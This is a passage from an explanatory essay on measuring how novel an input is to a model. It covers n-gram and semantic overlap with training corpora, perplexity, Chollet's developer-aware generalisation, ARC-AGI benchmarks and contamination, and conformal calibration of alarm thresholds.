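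The definition also depends on what counts as one mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that progress mainly requires better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms, and that methods such as sparse autoencoders identify active features rather than active mechanisms. Until researchers have better ways to identify mechanisms, a detector may flag a harmless new combination of features or miss a new mechanism that produces familiar ones. If the trusted set includes portable scans on which the classifier relied on the marker, the definition also treats that reliance as normal.

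### The hospital's four inputs and an ambiguous fifth

Suppose the hospital trains an ensemble of two networks. For each input, the table gives the probability that each network assigns to the first of two candidate labels, with the rest going to the second. The fifth input comes from the old scanner and is a scan on which two well-known conditions look alike. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
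|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, ordinary pneumonia | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Disease absent from training | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Rare condition | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.12 bits |
| Ambiguous scan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Entropy gives the ambiguous scan the same score as the cat, while mutual information correctly ranks the scan as familiar. Neither measure detects the unknown disease, because both networks classify it as pneumonia. The cat's high scores aren't guaranteed either, since both networks could confidently assign it the same wrong label, as the network trained on cars and trucks confidently mislabeled dogs.

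The other measures in this section offer limited help with the unknown disease. An autoencoder trained on the hospital's scans would reconstruct most of the image well, so a small patch of diseased lung may add little to the gradient. If the classifier responds to the shadow as it does to pneumonia, it reaches its answer for the same reason as on trusted scans, and a mechanistic detector should not flag it. Bayesian surprise could be large once a doctor has made the diagnosis, but only if the hospital's hypotheses allow for a disease outside the list.

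The new scanner's grain may be hard to reconstruct, which would give the scan a large gradient even if the classifier diagnoses it correctly. A mechanistic detector would be more useful here because it should accept the scan if the diagnosis depends on the pneumonia's shadow, and flag it if the classifier has mistaken grain for a shadow.

The result for the rare condition depends on what the hospital wants to learn. After three cases in 100,000 scans, a fourth hardly changes the estimate of how common the condition is, so the surprise about its frequency is small. But three scans are a poor guide to how the condition can look, so a fourth may considerably change beliefs about its appearance. If the trusted set contains none of the three, a mechanistic detector may also flag a correct diagnosis, because the features the classifier uses to recognise the condition were never active on trusted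 scans.

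## Checking an input against a language model's training text

So far, the hospital has known what its classifier learned from. Suppose it now uses a large language model to summarise radiologists' reports, and wants a warning when a report is unlike anything in the model's training data. Such a model learns from a corpus, a collection of text that may cover much of the public web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad corpora have blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

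The usual definition doesn't separate novel inputs from familiar ones, whether it is applied to single reports or to batches. Almost any single report could have appeared somewhere on the web, so no report is clearly outside the distribution. But the web contains little radiology, so every batch of the hospital's reports differs from it in distribution and counts as outside. Novel inputs can also cause failures despite the breadth of the corpus. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, language models cope with mild changes of style but can fail abruptly when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

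A corpus is easier to work with than a distribution because it is a finite list of documents. A researcher can determine whether a given text occurs in it and, after choosing a measure of similarity, which document is most similar to that text. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the corpus is the record of experience, E. The comparison requires access to the corpus, which many developers keep secret, so most of the research below uses models whose training text is public.

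### Exact overlap

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not appear in the training corpus.

Suppose each word is one token and the corpus contains only two documents, "the patient has a mild fever" and "she has no cough today". The new text is "the patient has no cough".

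| n | n-grams in the new text | Absent from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | none | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | "patient has no" | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | both | 100% |

Novelty never falls as n grows, because any sequence that contains a new sequence is also new. The same text can therefore count as entirely familiar at a small n and entirely novel at a large n.

*How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (McCoy et al., 2021) introduced this measure in a study of text generated by small models trained on 40 GB of web pages. The generated text had fewer new short n-grams than human text but more new long ones, according to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024). About 2–3% of the two-token sequences in the generated text were new, compared with 6% in human text.

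Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia-12B, a larger model trained on the Pile, a 1,254 GB corpus, and found the opposite pattern.

| Text | New 2-grams | New 10-grams | New 100-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Pythia-12B | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Written by people | 5% | 98% | 100% |

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference in scale may explain the reversal. Many of the long sequences that Pythia-12B copied were software licences and standard computer code, and one 64-token passage from a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The human text consisted of Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. They needed newer text because the Pile's own test set was contaminated, with a quarter of its documents sharing a 50-token sequence with the training portion.

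### Searching trillions of tokens

Checking one phrase by reading a whole corpus would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the seven-word corpus "has no cough she has no fever", the list is:

| Starting position | Text from that position |
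|---|---|
| 3 | cough she has no fever |
| 7 | fever |
| 1 | has no cough she has no fever |
| 5 | has no fever |
| 2 | no cough she has no fever |
| 6 | no fever |
| 4 | she has no fever |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. To count "has no", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, here the third and fourth, so the phrase occurs twice. It finds each entry by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. With five trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings per entry.

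The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the five trillion tokens that Liu, Min and colleagues indexed. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting how often a phrase of any length occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A table of every five-token sequence in that corpus would take 28 terabytes and would not cover longer sequences.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same index to show which parts of a language model's answer appear word for word in its training data. It covers the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and works in five steps.

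1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch. A stretch can't cross the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain uncommon words. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens and prefers the lowest products. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches.
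3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant their words are to the whole conversation.

The sorted list makes the first step fast. A search for "has no rash" in the small corpus above ends just after "has no fever". No other entry shares a longer opening with the phrase, so the longest match is "has no". One search from each position in the answer therefore finds all the matches. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

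OLMoTrace searches the training text for matches to a model's answers, but the hospital could search for matches to a report in the same way. The hospital would need the complete list of matches from the first step, because OLMoTrace highlights only the stretches it keeps in the second step, so a passage without highlighting isn't necessarily new. Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that a document caused the model's answer.

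### New wording without new content

An exact-overlap check counts a paraphrase as new. The input "today she is not coughing" shares no two-word sequence with the training sentence "she has no cough today", although the two mean the same thing.

Computer code has the same problem, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code altered in this way. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token extracts, which rarely included a renamed item. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupted the match and left only short fragments that many unrelated programs also contained.

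When n is large, even routine sentences count as new. Liu, Min and colleagues took human text that was not in their copy of the Pile and, for each token, found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurred in that copy. Half of these runs had six tokens or fewer, although the corpus had 360 billion tokens.

Merrill and colleagues estimate that almost all sequences of 23 or more tokens should be new in text that nobody has copied. They assume that nine in ten tokens involve at least 1.8 bits of choice, equivalent to about 3.5 equally likely options. A sequence of 24 tokens can then take about 2^39, or 500 billion, different forms. Their version of the Pile has only 334 billion tokens, so it can't contain all of these forms, however ordinary they are.

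The evidence from a search therefore depends on the length of the sequence searched for. If a 50-token sequence from a report occurs in the corpus, the model has almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it, but if the sequence doesn't occur, the hospital has learned almost nothing. For a three-token sequence, a match means little, and the lack of one is more informative.

Even when exact overlap identifies new wording, readers may not find the text original. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in stories by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer judged that it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of ratings did not meet all three criteria. Some creative expressions used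 ordinary word sequences, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

The writers rated few expressions of any kind as novel, so the 91% figure is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems. The odds that an expression was judged creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, but the measure was still an unreliable guide to any single expression.

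Increasing n-gram novelty may not produce new ideas either. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) changed how a model chooses its next token so that it favoured words further from the recent context. The share of new four-token sequences rose from 21.5% to 45.5%. Using other models, he applied the method to story writing and a packing problem and detected no improvement in the ideas, though the story test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

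### Overlap of meaning

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare texts by meaning, using embeddings. If φ(y) is the embedding of a generated text y, and C is the corpus, the novelty of y is

min [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))], where the minimum runs over every document d in C

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula again gives the smallest dissimilarity, with the training corpus as the reference. Davydov and colleagues leave out the threshold and treat novelty as a matter of degree.

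They applied the definition to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data. The procedure has four main steps.

1. They cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens and computed an embedding for each. Neighbouring chunks share 50 tokens, which reduces the risk of separating a passage from its context. The embeddings and their index take up about 20 terabytes.
2. For each generated text, they retrieved the 100 chunks with the most similar embeddings.
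3. They divided the generated text into pieces of a fixed length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and compared each piece with the 100 chunks by a slower and more precise method called late interaction. They kept the highest similarity for each piece.
4. They divided this similarity by the median for human text of the same kind and length that was not in the corpus.

A single embedding compresses a whole passage into one list of numbers, which can hide small differences. Late interaction keeps a separate list for every token. For each token of the piece, it finds the highest similarity to any token of the chunk, then adds up these similarities. Suppose the piece is "no cough" and the chunk is "without coughing". If "no" has a similarity of 0.8 to "without" and 0.1 to "coughing", while "cough" has 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which is high even though the two phrases share no words.

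The division is necessary because even new human text resembles something in a large corpus. A score of 1 then means the piece is about as similar to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher score means it is less novel.

Retrieving 100 chunks seems to have been enough for whole texts, since the best match after late interaction usually came from the first 20 and rarely from the last ten. But Davydov and colleagues retrieve the chunks once, using the whole text, and reuse them for every piece. If a long report on pneumonia contained one sentence copied from a document about something else, the 100 chunks might not include any from that document.

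When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was more similar to the corpus than new human text, even in pieces hundreds of tokens long. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than exact matching had suggested. When the models continued a human-written passage, their scores were close to 1. Answers to school mathematics problems stayed close to the corpus, probably because there are few ways to write a correct solution, while answers to general questions were more novel. In SmolLM2, smaller models produced more novel text than larger ones, and models further trained to follow instructions produced more novel text than those without that training.

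Nonsensical text scores as novel because it is far from every document. To keep this from distorting the results, Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers where they could check them. One of their examples suggests that the check was imperfect. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a model without instruction training answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, while its instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The benchmark's answer is that the gum passes through. Davydov and colleagues counted both models' answers as correct, but the more novel one is harder to reconcile with the benchmark's.

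The comparisons also depend somewhat on the human text used in the last step. With a different set of human answers, two of the instruction-trained models swapped places, but the main findings remained. To check the score, one person judged, for each of 149 questions, which of two answers was more novel or creative, and agreed with the score 83% of the time.

### From outputs to inputs

Davydov and colleagues score what a model writes, whereas the hospital wants to score what the model receives. The search hardly changes, since the hospital can replace φ(y) with the embedding of a report. But the calibration needs new reference texts, which should be ordinary reports that the hospital knows are absent from the corpus and that match the new reports in length and type.

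Similarity between an input and the corpus shows only that the model has trained on something like that input, whereas similarity between an answer and the corpus suggests that the model may be reusing its training data. Having trained on similar inputs doesn't guarantee a good answer. For example, the corpus may contain thousands of copies of an unsolved mathematical problem and no solution.

A request and the text pasted in with it may also differ in novelty. Suppose a doctor pastes in an ordinary pneumonia report and asks the model to rewrite it as instructions for a robot that moves patients. Most of the tokens belong to the report, so a search using the whole input will mainly find other reports. The hospital would have to score the request separately to notice that it is unusual.

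Garbled text is less of a problem when checking inputs than when studying originality, where it has to be excluded. A hospital, for example, would probably want a warning if a damaged file produced a report full of random characters.

### Perplexity when the corpus is closed

If the developer doesn't release the corpus, the hospital can't search it but could use the corpora of other models as a guide. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, measures how much its images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. It estimates that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of them, and uses this result as evidence that its images are also out-of-distribution for closed models. This argument depends on the assumption that closed models learned from similar data.

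Perplexity is a more direct stand-in, because it uses the model's own predictions. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been chosen from four equally likely options. Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as the average −log p per token, so it measures how improbable a text is, adjusted for length.

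Some evidence suggests that perplexity reflects the training text. Merrill and colleagues found that models predict the end of an n-gram better if the n-gram appeared more often in training. But the relationship is loose. Liu, Min and colleagues looked at tokens in human text to which Llama 2, a language model from Meta, gave very low probabilities. For more than 20% of them, the longest matching context in the Pile was usually followed by that same token. The Pile may differ from Llama 2's training data, but the result suggests that a model can give a word a low probability even when a large public corpus contains a clear precedent for it.

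A text can have high perplexity without being novel, because perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. Suppose a sentence in the training text ends with a random five-digit reference number. Unless the model has memorised the number, the best it can do is give each digit a probability of 1/10, so the digits have a perplexity of 10, the same as in a sentence the model has never seen. Spelling mistakes and unusual names also raise the perplexity of a text with familiar content.

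The opposite error occurs when a new text is easy to predict. If someone pastes an unpublished paragraph into a prompt twice, the second copy will usually have low perplexity because the model can copy the first. More generally, Ono Filho cites work showing that language models give higher probabilities to tokens already in their context, even irrelevant ones. A long input may therefore seem more familiar just because it repeats itself.

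### Do improbable prompts lead to new ideas?

Ono Filho tested whether unusual prompts lead a model to unusual answers, using five kinds of input. These included typical requests, pairs of distant concepts, and elaborate improbable contexts, with about 15 inputs of each kind. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, developed each input into an idea, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged how much each idea added to its nearest known equivalent.

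He measured how improbable each input was by its average embedding distance from the ten most similar of 10,000 ordinary instructions, and by its perplexity under a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Neither measure tracked the judged novelty of the ideas, with correlations below 0.2 in absolute value. Typical requests did as well as or better than every improbable kind of input.

The experiment was small. Pooling all five groups gives about 75 inputs, so a measured correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.4. The judge also came from the same family as the model that developed the ideas, so the two may have had similar biases about originality. Ono Filho concludes only that improbable prompts showed no benefit under the measures he tested.

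The result also doesn't show that embedding distance and perplexity are bad measures of an input's novelty, because the experiment compared them with the novelty of the output. Neither measure used Claude's training text, so a prompt could have been far from the 10,000 instructions and still have had many precedents in that text. The experiment suggests that a tester who cares about new ideas should judge the ideas themselves.

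### Four reports at the hospital

The hospital's four inputs were images, but similar cases can arise in its written reports:

- a report of ordinary pneumonia in an unfamiliar template;
- a report of a disease that doctors first described after the corpus was collected;
- an advertisement for a cat-sitter, which somebody pasted in by mistake;
- a report of a rare condition that only three documents in the corpus describe.

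Checking for new ten-token sequences would not distinguish these cases, because most such sequences would be new in all four texts. Measuring distance in meaning should correctly classify the pneumonia report as familiar. It would also classify the advertisement as familiar, because the web contains many similar ones, unless the hospital used its own past reports as the reference. The result for the rare-condition report would again depend on how many precedents the hospital requires.

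The report of the new disease may be close in meaning to many pneumonia reports, and its perplexity may be close to theirs too. Suppose an ordinary report has 300 tokens and averages 2 bits per token, a perplexity of 4. If the new disease's name takes up four tokens at 12 bits each, the average rises to 2.13 bits and the perplexity to only 4.4. An ordinary pneumonia report in an unfamiliar template that raised the average to 2.5 bits would have a perplexity of 5.7, so it would seem more novel than the report of the new disease.

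Searching the corpus for the disease's exact name would work better than any score for the whole report, because it would show whether the model trained on any document that uses the name. The hospital would still have to check for older names, since doctors may have described the same disease before it got its present name.

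## Showing that a task is new to a system and its makers

Even a complete search of the training text can't show that a task is new, because training is only one way to prepare a system. Suppose the hospital's developers expect reports of new diseases and write a rule that sends any report with an unlisted disease name to a doctor. The system then handles such a report correctly, although no training document mentions the disease. This success is little evidence of how the system copes with unforeseen cases, because its developers foresaw this one.

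Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. He distinguishes two kinds, according to whose past counts:

- system-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not encountered;
- developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

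Developer-aware generalisation is the same as system-centric generalisation if the developers count as part of the system. To test it, the tester has to compare a task with everything that went into the system, including its training data and its developers' rules and design choices.

Suppose the hospital's developers also added a step that corrects the contrast and grain of scans from unfamiliar machines, and a filter that rejects anything that isn't a chest X-ray.

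| Input | Absent from the training data | Also unforeseen by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, ordinary pneumonia | yes | no |
| Disease absent from training | yes | yes |
| Photograph of a cat | yes | no |
| Rare condition | no | no |

Only the unknown disease tests developer-aware generalisation. If the system rejects the cat, the credit belongs to whoever thought of the filter.

Chollet wants a task to be new to the developers as well as the system, because developers who know the task can solve it themselves and build the solution into the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its author knew what such puzzles looked like, so he could work out a general solution and write it into the program. Testing a system on many tasks instead of one doesn't remove the problem if the developers know all the tasks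 in advance.

### Measuring preparation

Chollet also gives a formula for preparation. Let H(S) be the length in bits of the shortest program that solves a task, and H(S | system) its length when it can reuse anything the system already contains. The system's priors, which are what it has before training, are

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S)

Each step of training then adds experience, which is the further reduction from the new data, again divided by H(S). Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits from scratch and 400 bits with the help of the untrained system, so the priors are 0.6. If the first batch of examples reduces the 400 bits to 250, it adds 0.15 of experience. A second copy of the batch adds nothing if the system learned all it could from the first. In Chollet's scheme, a system that reaches the same skill with less preparation is more intelligent.

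No program can compute these shortest lengths in general, so the formula can't be applied directly. Testers instead try to design tasks that nobody could have prepared much for.

### Hand-made puzzles and hidden tests

Chollet's own attempt was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks gives about three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid.

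Three features of the design limit how much developers can prepare a system for the tasks. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The tasks assume only a stated list of basic knowledge, close to what psychologists think is innate: objects persist and can touch, agents have goals, and small numbers and simple shapes behave in familiar ways. 200 of the tasks are also secret, so developers cannot solve them in advance and build the answers into a system.

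Chollet warned that many tasks might share concepts, which could allow shortcuts. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best score rose to 53.5% in the 2024 competition. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), was meant to test harder combinations of rules.

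The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs both benchmarks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes leading models have since overfitted to them, whether or not their developers intended it. The paper describes how a developer could do this without seeing any secret tasks. A model generates puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of this kind are far from something in the training data.

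As evidence, the paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. It doesn't show that any secret task had leaked, or how much the training raised the model's score.

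### A new format

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions and no stated goal. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the designers gave the hidden games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. They also tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it the first time they encountered it. A system's failure therefore can't be explained by the game being impossible without training.

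Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. In practice, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

This test detects only near-duplicates. Suppose each game has a 100-line solution, and the two solutions share 60 lines. A joint program needs 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 lines, which is 30% shorter than 200, so the games count as distinct. A 50% reduction would require a single 100-line program that solves both. The test also compares the games only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either is new to a model and its developers.

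*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which is preparing for particular games, from domain-specific overfitting, which is preparing for games of this type. To illustrate the first, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, and it refuses to publish official scores on those games. Examples of the second are training on thousands of imitation games and building suitable strategies into the harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, sends the model's actions back to the game, and controls what the model retains between turns.

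In an early test, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tried the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on a different game. The foundation concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game was among the original three, so the results show only that a harness may help with one game and not another.

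The score for each completed level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and incomplete levels score zero. The table shows official scores from 2026.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
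| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the paper's April revision and was the best of any leading model at release. A model would get the same score by completing only the easy first level, at human efficiency, in about four of 55 five-level games.

### Did the models improve, or did the games become familiar?

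The two September results come from the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The hidden games were equally new under both harnesses, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% measures the effect of memory, not novelty.

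A lack of memory between moves may also explain some of the earlier failures. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. Under the standard harness, the model had to work out each game afresh after every move. A low score on a new task is therefore weak evidence that novelty made the task hard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two harnesses.

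Astra's results can be read as evidence that AI systems can now handle novelty. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model a step change in solving novel environments. Its results on the hidden games support his claim, as does the way it played. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, which looks more like working out a game than recalling one.

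A sceptic could argue that the type of game was already familiar, even though the individual games were new. The foundation had published three sample games in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to prepare for the format before Astra's test. A system can learn from samples that the first level is a tutorial, that later levels combine earlier mechanics, and that progress depends on experimenting with a few controls. This knowledge helps with every game, though it isn't enough to solve any particular one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related objection, that Astra's record depends on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection is weaker for the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI uses the same two memory features in its ordinary products and those features contain no advice about games.

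Small models can achieve a lot when their developers prepare them for a task's format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC data and designed around the two-dimensional layout of the grids. The company reports that the network solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2's, which use the same kind of grid. Each task has its own rule, so both sets tested system-centric generalisation. But the developers knew the format well, and their knowledge helped much less when the rules became more complex.

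Both readings of Astra's score can be right, because one concerns what was new to Astra and the other what was new to its makers. The hidden games were probably new to Astra, and it learned them quickly, but its makers already knew about this type of game. The score is therefore poor evidence of how Astra would cope with a kind of task nobody had described to them. ARC Prize's report covers how Astra played but not how OpenAI trained it, so we can't tell from it how much practice the model had with similar games. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

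Researchers could test Astra on tasks that require the same basic knowledge but use a different interface. If it scored about as well, familiarity with the format would be a less likely explanation for its original score.

### When a task stops being new

A task is new in this sense only as of a particular date. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. In each one, a model has to repair code so that it passes a set of tests. The original repairs are public, so a problem that was new to one model may be in the next model's training data.

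OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores above about 84% must have passed some of these problems. It may have chosen a solution that the tests accept, or it may have reproduced the published repair from memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

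Contamination of this kind can happen without cheating, because a developer who collects public code for training will collect the answers too. Testers therefore need to search the training text where it is available and also check in other ways that a task is still new. Four such checks are common, and each can mislead.

The simplest way to show that a task is new is to use one created after the model's training data were collected. OpenAI cites a user's demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so the training data may contain a good deal of relevant information in discussions of the original. A recent task can also be an old one reworded. The task must have been created after every stage of training, and even then a model with web access can look up an answer published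 the day before the test.

Keeping a task secret keeps it new for longer, but only until somebody uses it. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the tasks to the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts a small risk of leakage for the 55 hidden games it uses for such tests, and keeps another 55 under tighter control for a competition. Secrecy also does little to stop developers from preparing for a test if the secret tasks closely resemble public ones, as ARC-AGI-1 showed.

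To test a model with perturbed copies, the tester changes details such as names, numbers or the order of steps, and compares the model's scores on the two versions. Suppose a model solves 80% of the original problems and 60% of the copies. Memorisation might explain the drop, but the copies might also be harder. If people who have seen neither version score 90% and 85%, the copies are only slightly harder, and memorisation becomes more likely. Equal scores aren't conclusive either, because the developer may have trained the model on similar copies. Chollet proposes a more demanding version for games, similar to Langley's transformations of an environment. The tester changes the rules, rather than just adding new levels, so that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly doesn't play the variant perfectly.

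In a recall test, the tester gives the model part of a problem and checks whether it can supply the rest. If the model reproduces an arbitrary detail, such as a reference number or an odd variable name, it has almost certainly seen the text. Supplying a predictable continuation doesn't show this. Failing the test is also weak evidence that the problem is new to the model, because a model can learn a method from a solution without being able to recite it. Gemini's use of ARC's colours was in effect an accidental recall test, and it showed that the model knew the format, not that it had seen any particular puzzle.

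### Is a task built from known parts new?

All the ARC benchmarks are built from a short list of basic concepts. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, writes that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks is present in its training tasks. Chollet expected that a successful solver might work by recombining pieces of programs that had been useful before. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver along these lines without a neural network. It searches for short programs using pattern-matchers based on the same basic concepts, and solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. A task that can be solved by recombination alone may not seem new.

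But there are far more combinations than parts. With 20 known operations, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences of four. A training set of 1,000 tasks, each using one sequence, would cover less than 1% of them, even if it included every operation many times.

Such tasks score low on novelty under Chollet's formula. Suppose each operation takes 200 bits to write from scratch, so that a sequence of four different ones takes 800 bits. A system that already contains all 20 operations only has to specify which ones to use and in what order. That takes 4 × log₂ 20, or about 17 bits, so its priors are 0.98. A sequence of ten operations takes 2,000 bits from scratch and 43 bits for this system, so the priors are again 0.98.

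Yet the longer task is much harder to solve by search. At a million candidates a second, checking every sequence of four takes less than a fifth of a second, while checking every sequence of ten takes about four months. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it measures missing information, not the computation needed to find the right combination. Chollet mentions that one could measure computation separately. Much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from combination, since its later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

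A tester therefore has to state which parts count as known, just as anyone measuring n-gram novelty has to state n. Chollet lists the basic knowledge he counts as known, so others can dispute his choice.

It also matters whether the system can combine parts it has learned separately. Suppose a scan shows both ordinary pneumonia and the rare condition, and the hospital's training data contain scans of each but none of both together. If a classifier can assign several labels, the scan tests whether it can recognise each condition in the presence of the other. A classifier that must choose one label cannot give the correct answer, so the combination is in effect an unknown disease for that system.

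## Setting the threshold and testing the measure

A tester who has chosen a reference and a novelty score still has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Testers usually have many familiar inputs and few novel ones, so they normally set the threshold from familiar data alone.

1. Set aside some familiar inputs, called the calibration set, that played no part in training the model or fitting the score.
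2. Compute the novelty score of each one.
3. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs that the system may wrongly flag.
4. Place the threshold so that new familiar inputs will exceed it no more often than that.

The last step is easy to get wrong with a small calibration set. Suppose the hospital calibrates on the twenty familiar scans from the first section, with scores 1 through 20, and wants a false alarm rate of 5%. A threshold of 19 accepts 95% of those twenty scans. But a new familiar scan is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold if it takes either of the top two. The false alarm rate is therefore 2 in 21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate.

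### What a conformal p-value guarantees

A conformal p-value avoids this mistake by counting the new input as part of the ranking. With n calibration inputs, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The table applies the formula to the five novel scans from the first section.

| Score of the novel scan | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
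|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 17.5 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 19.5 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.048 |

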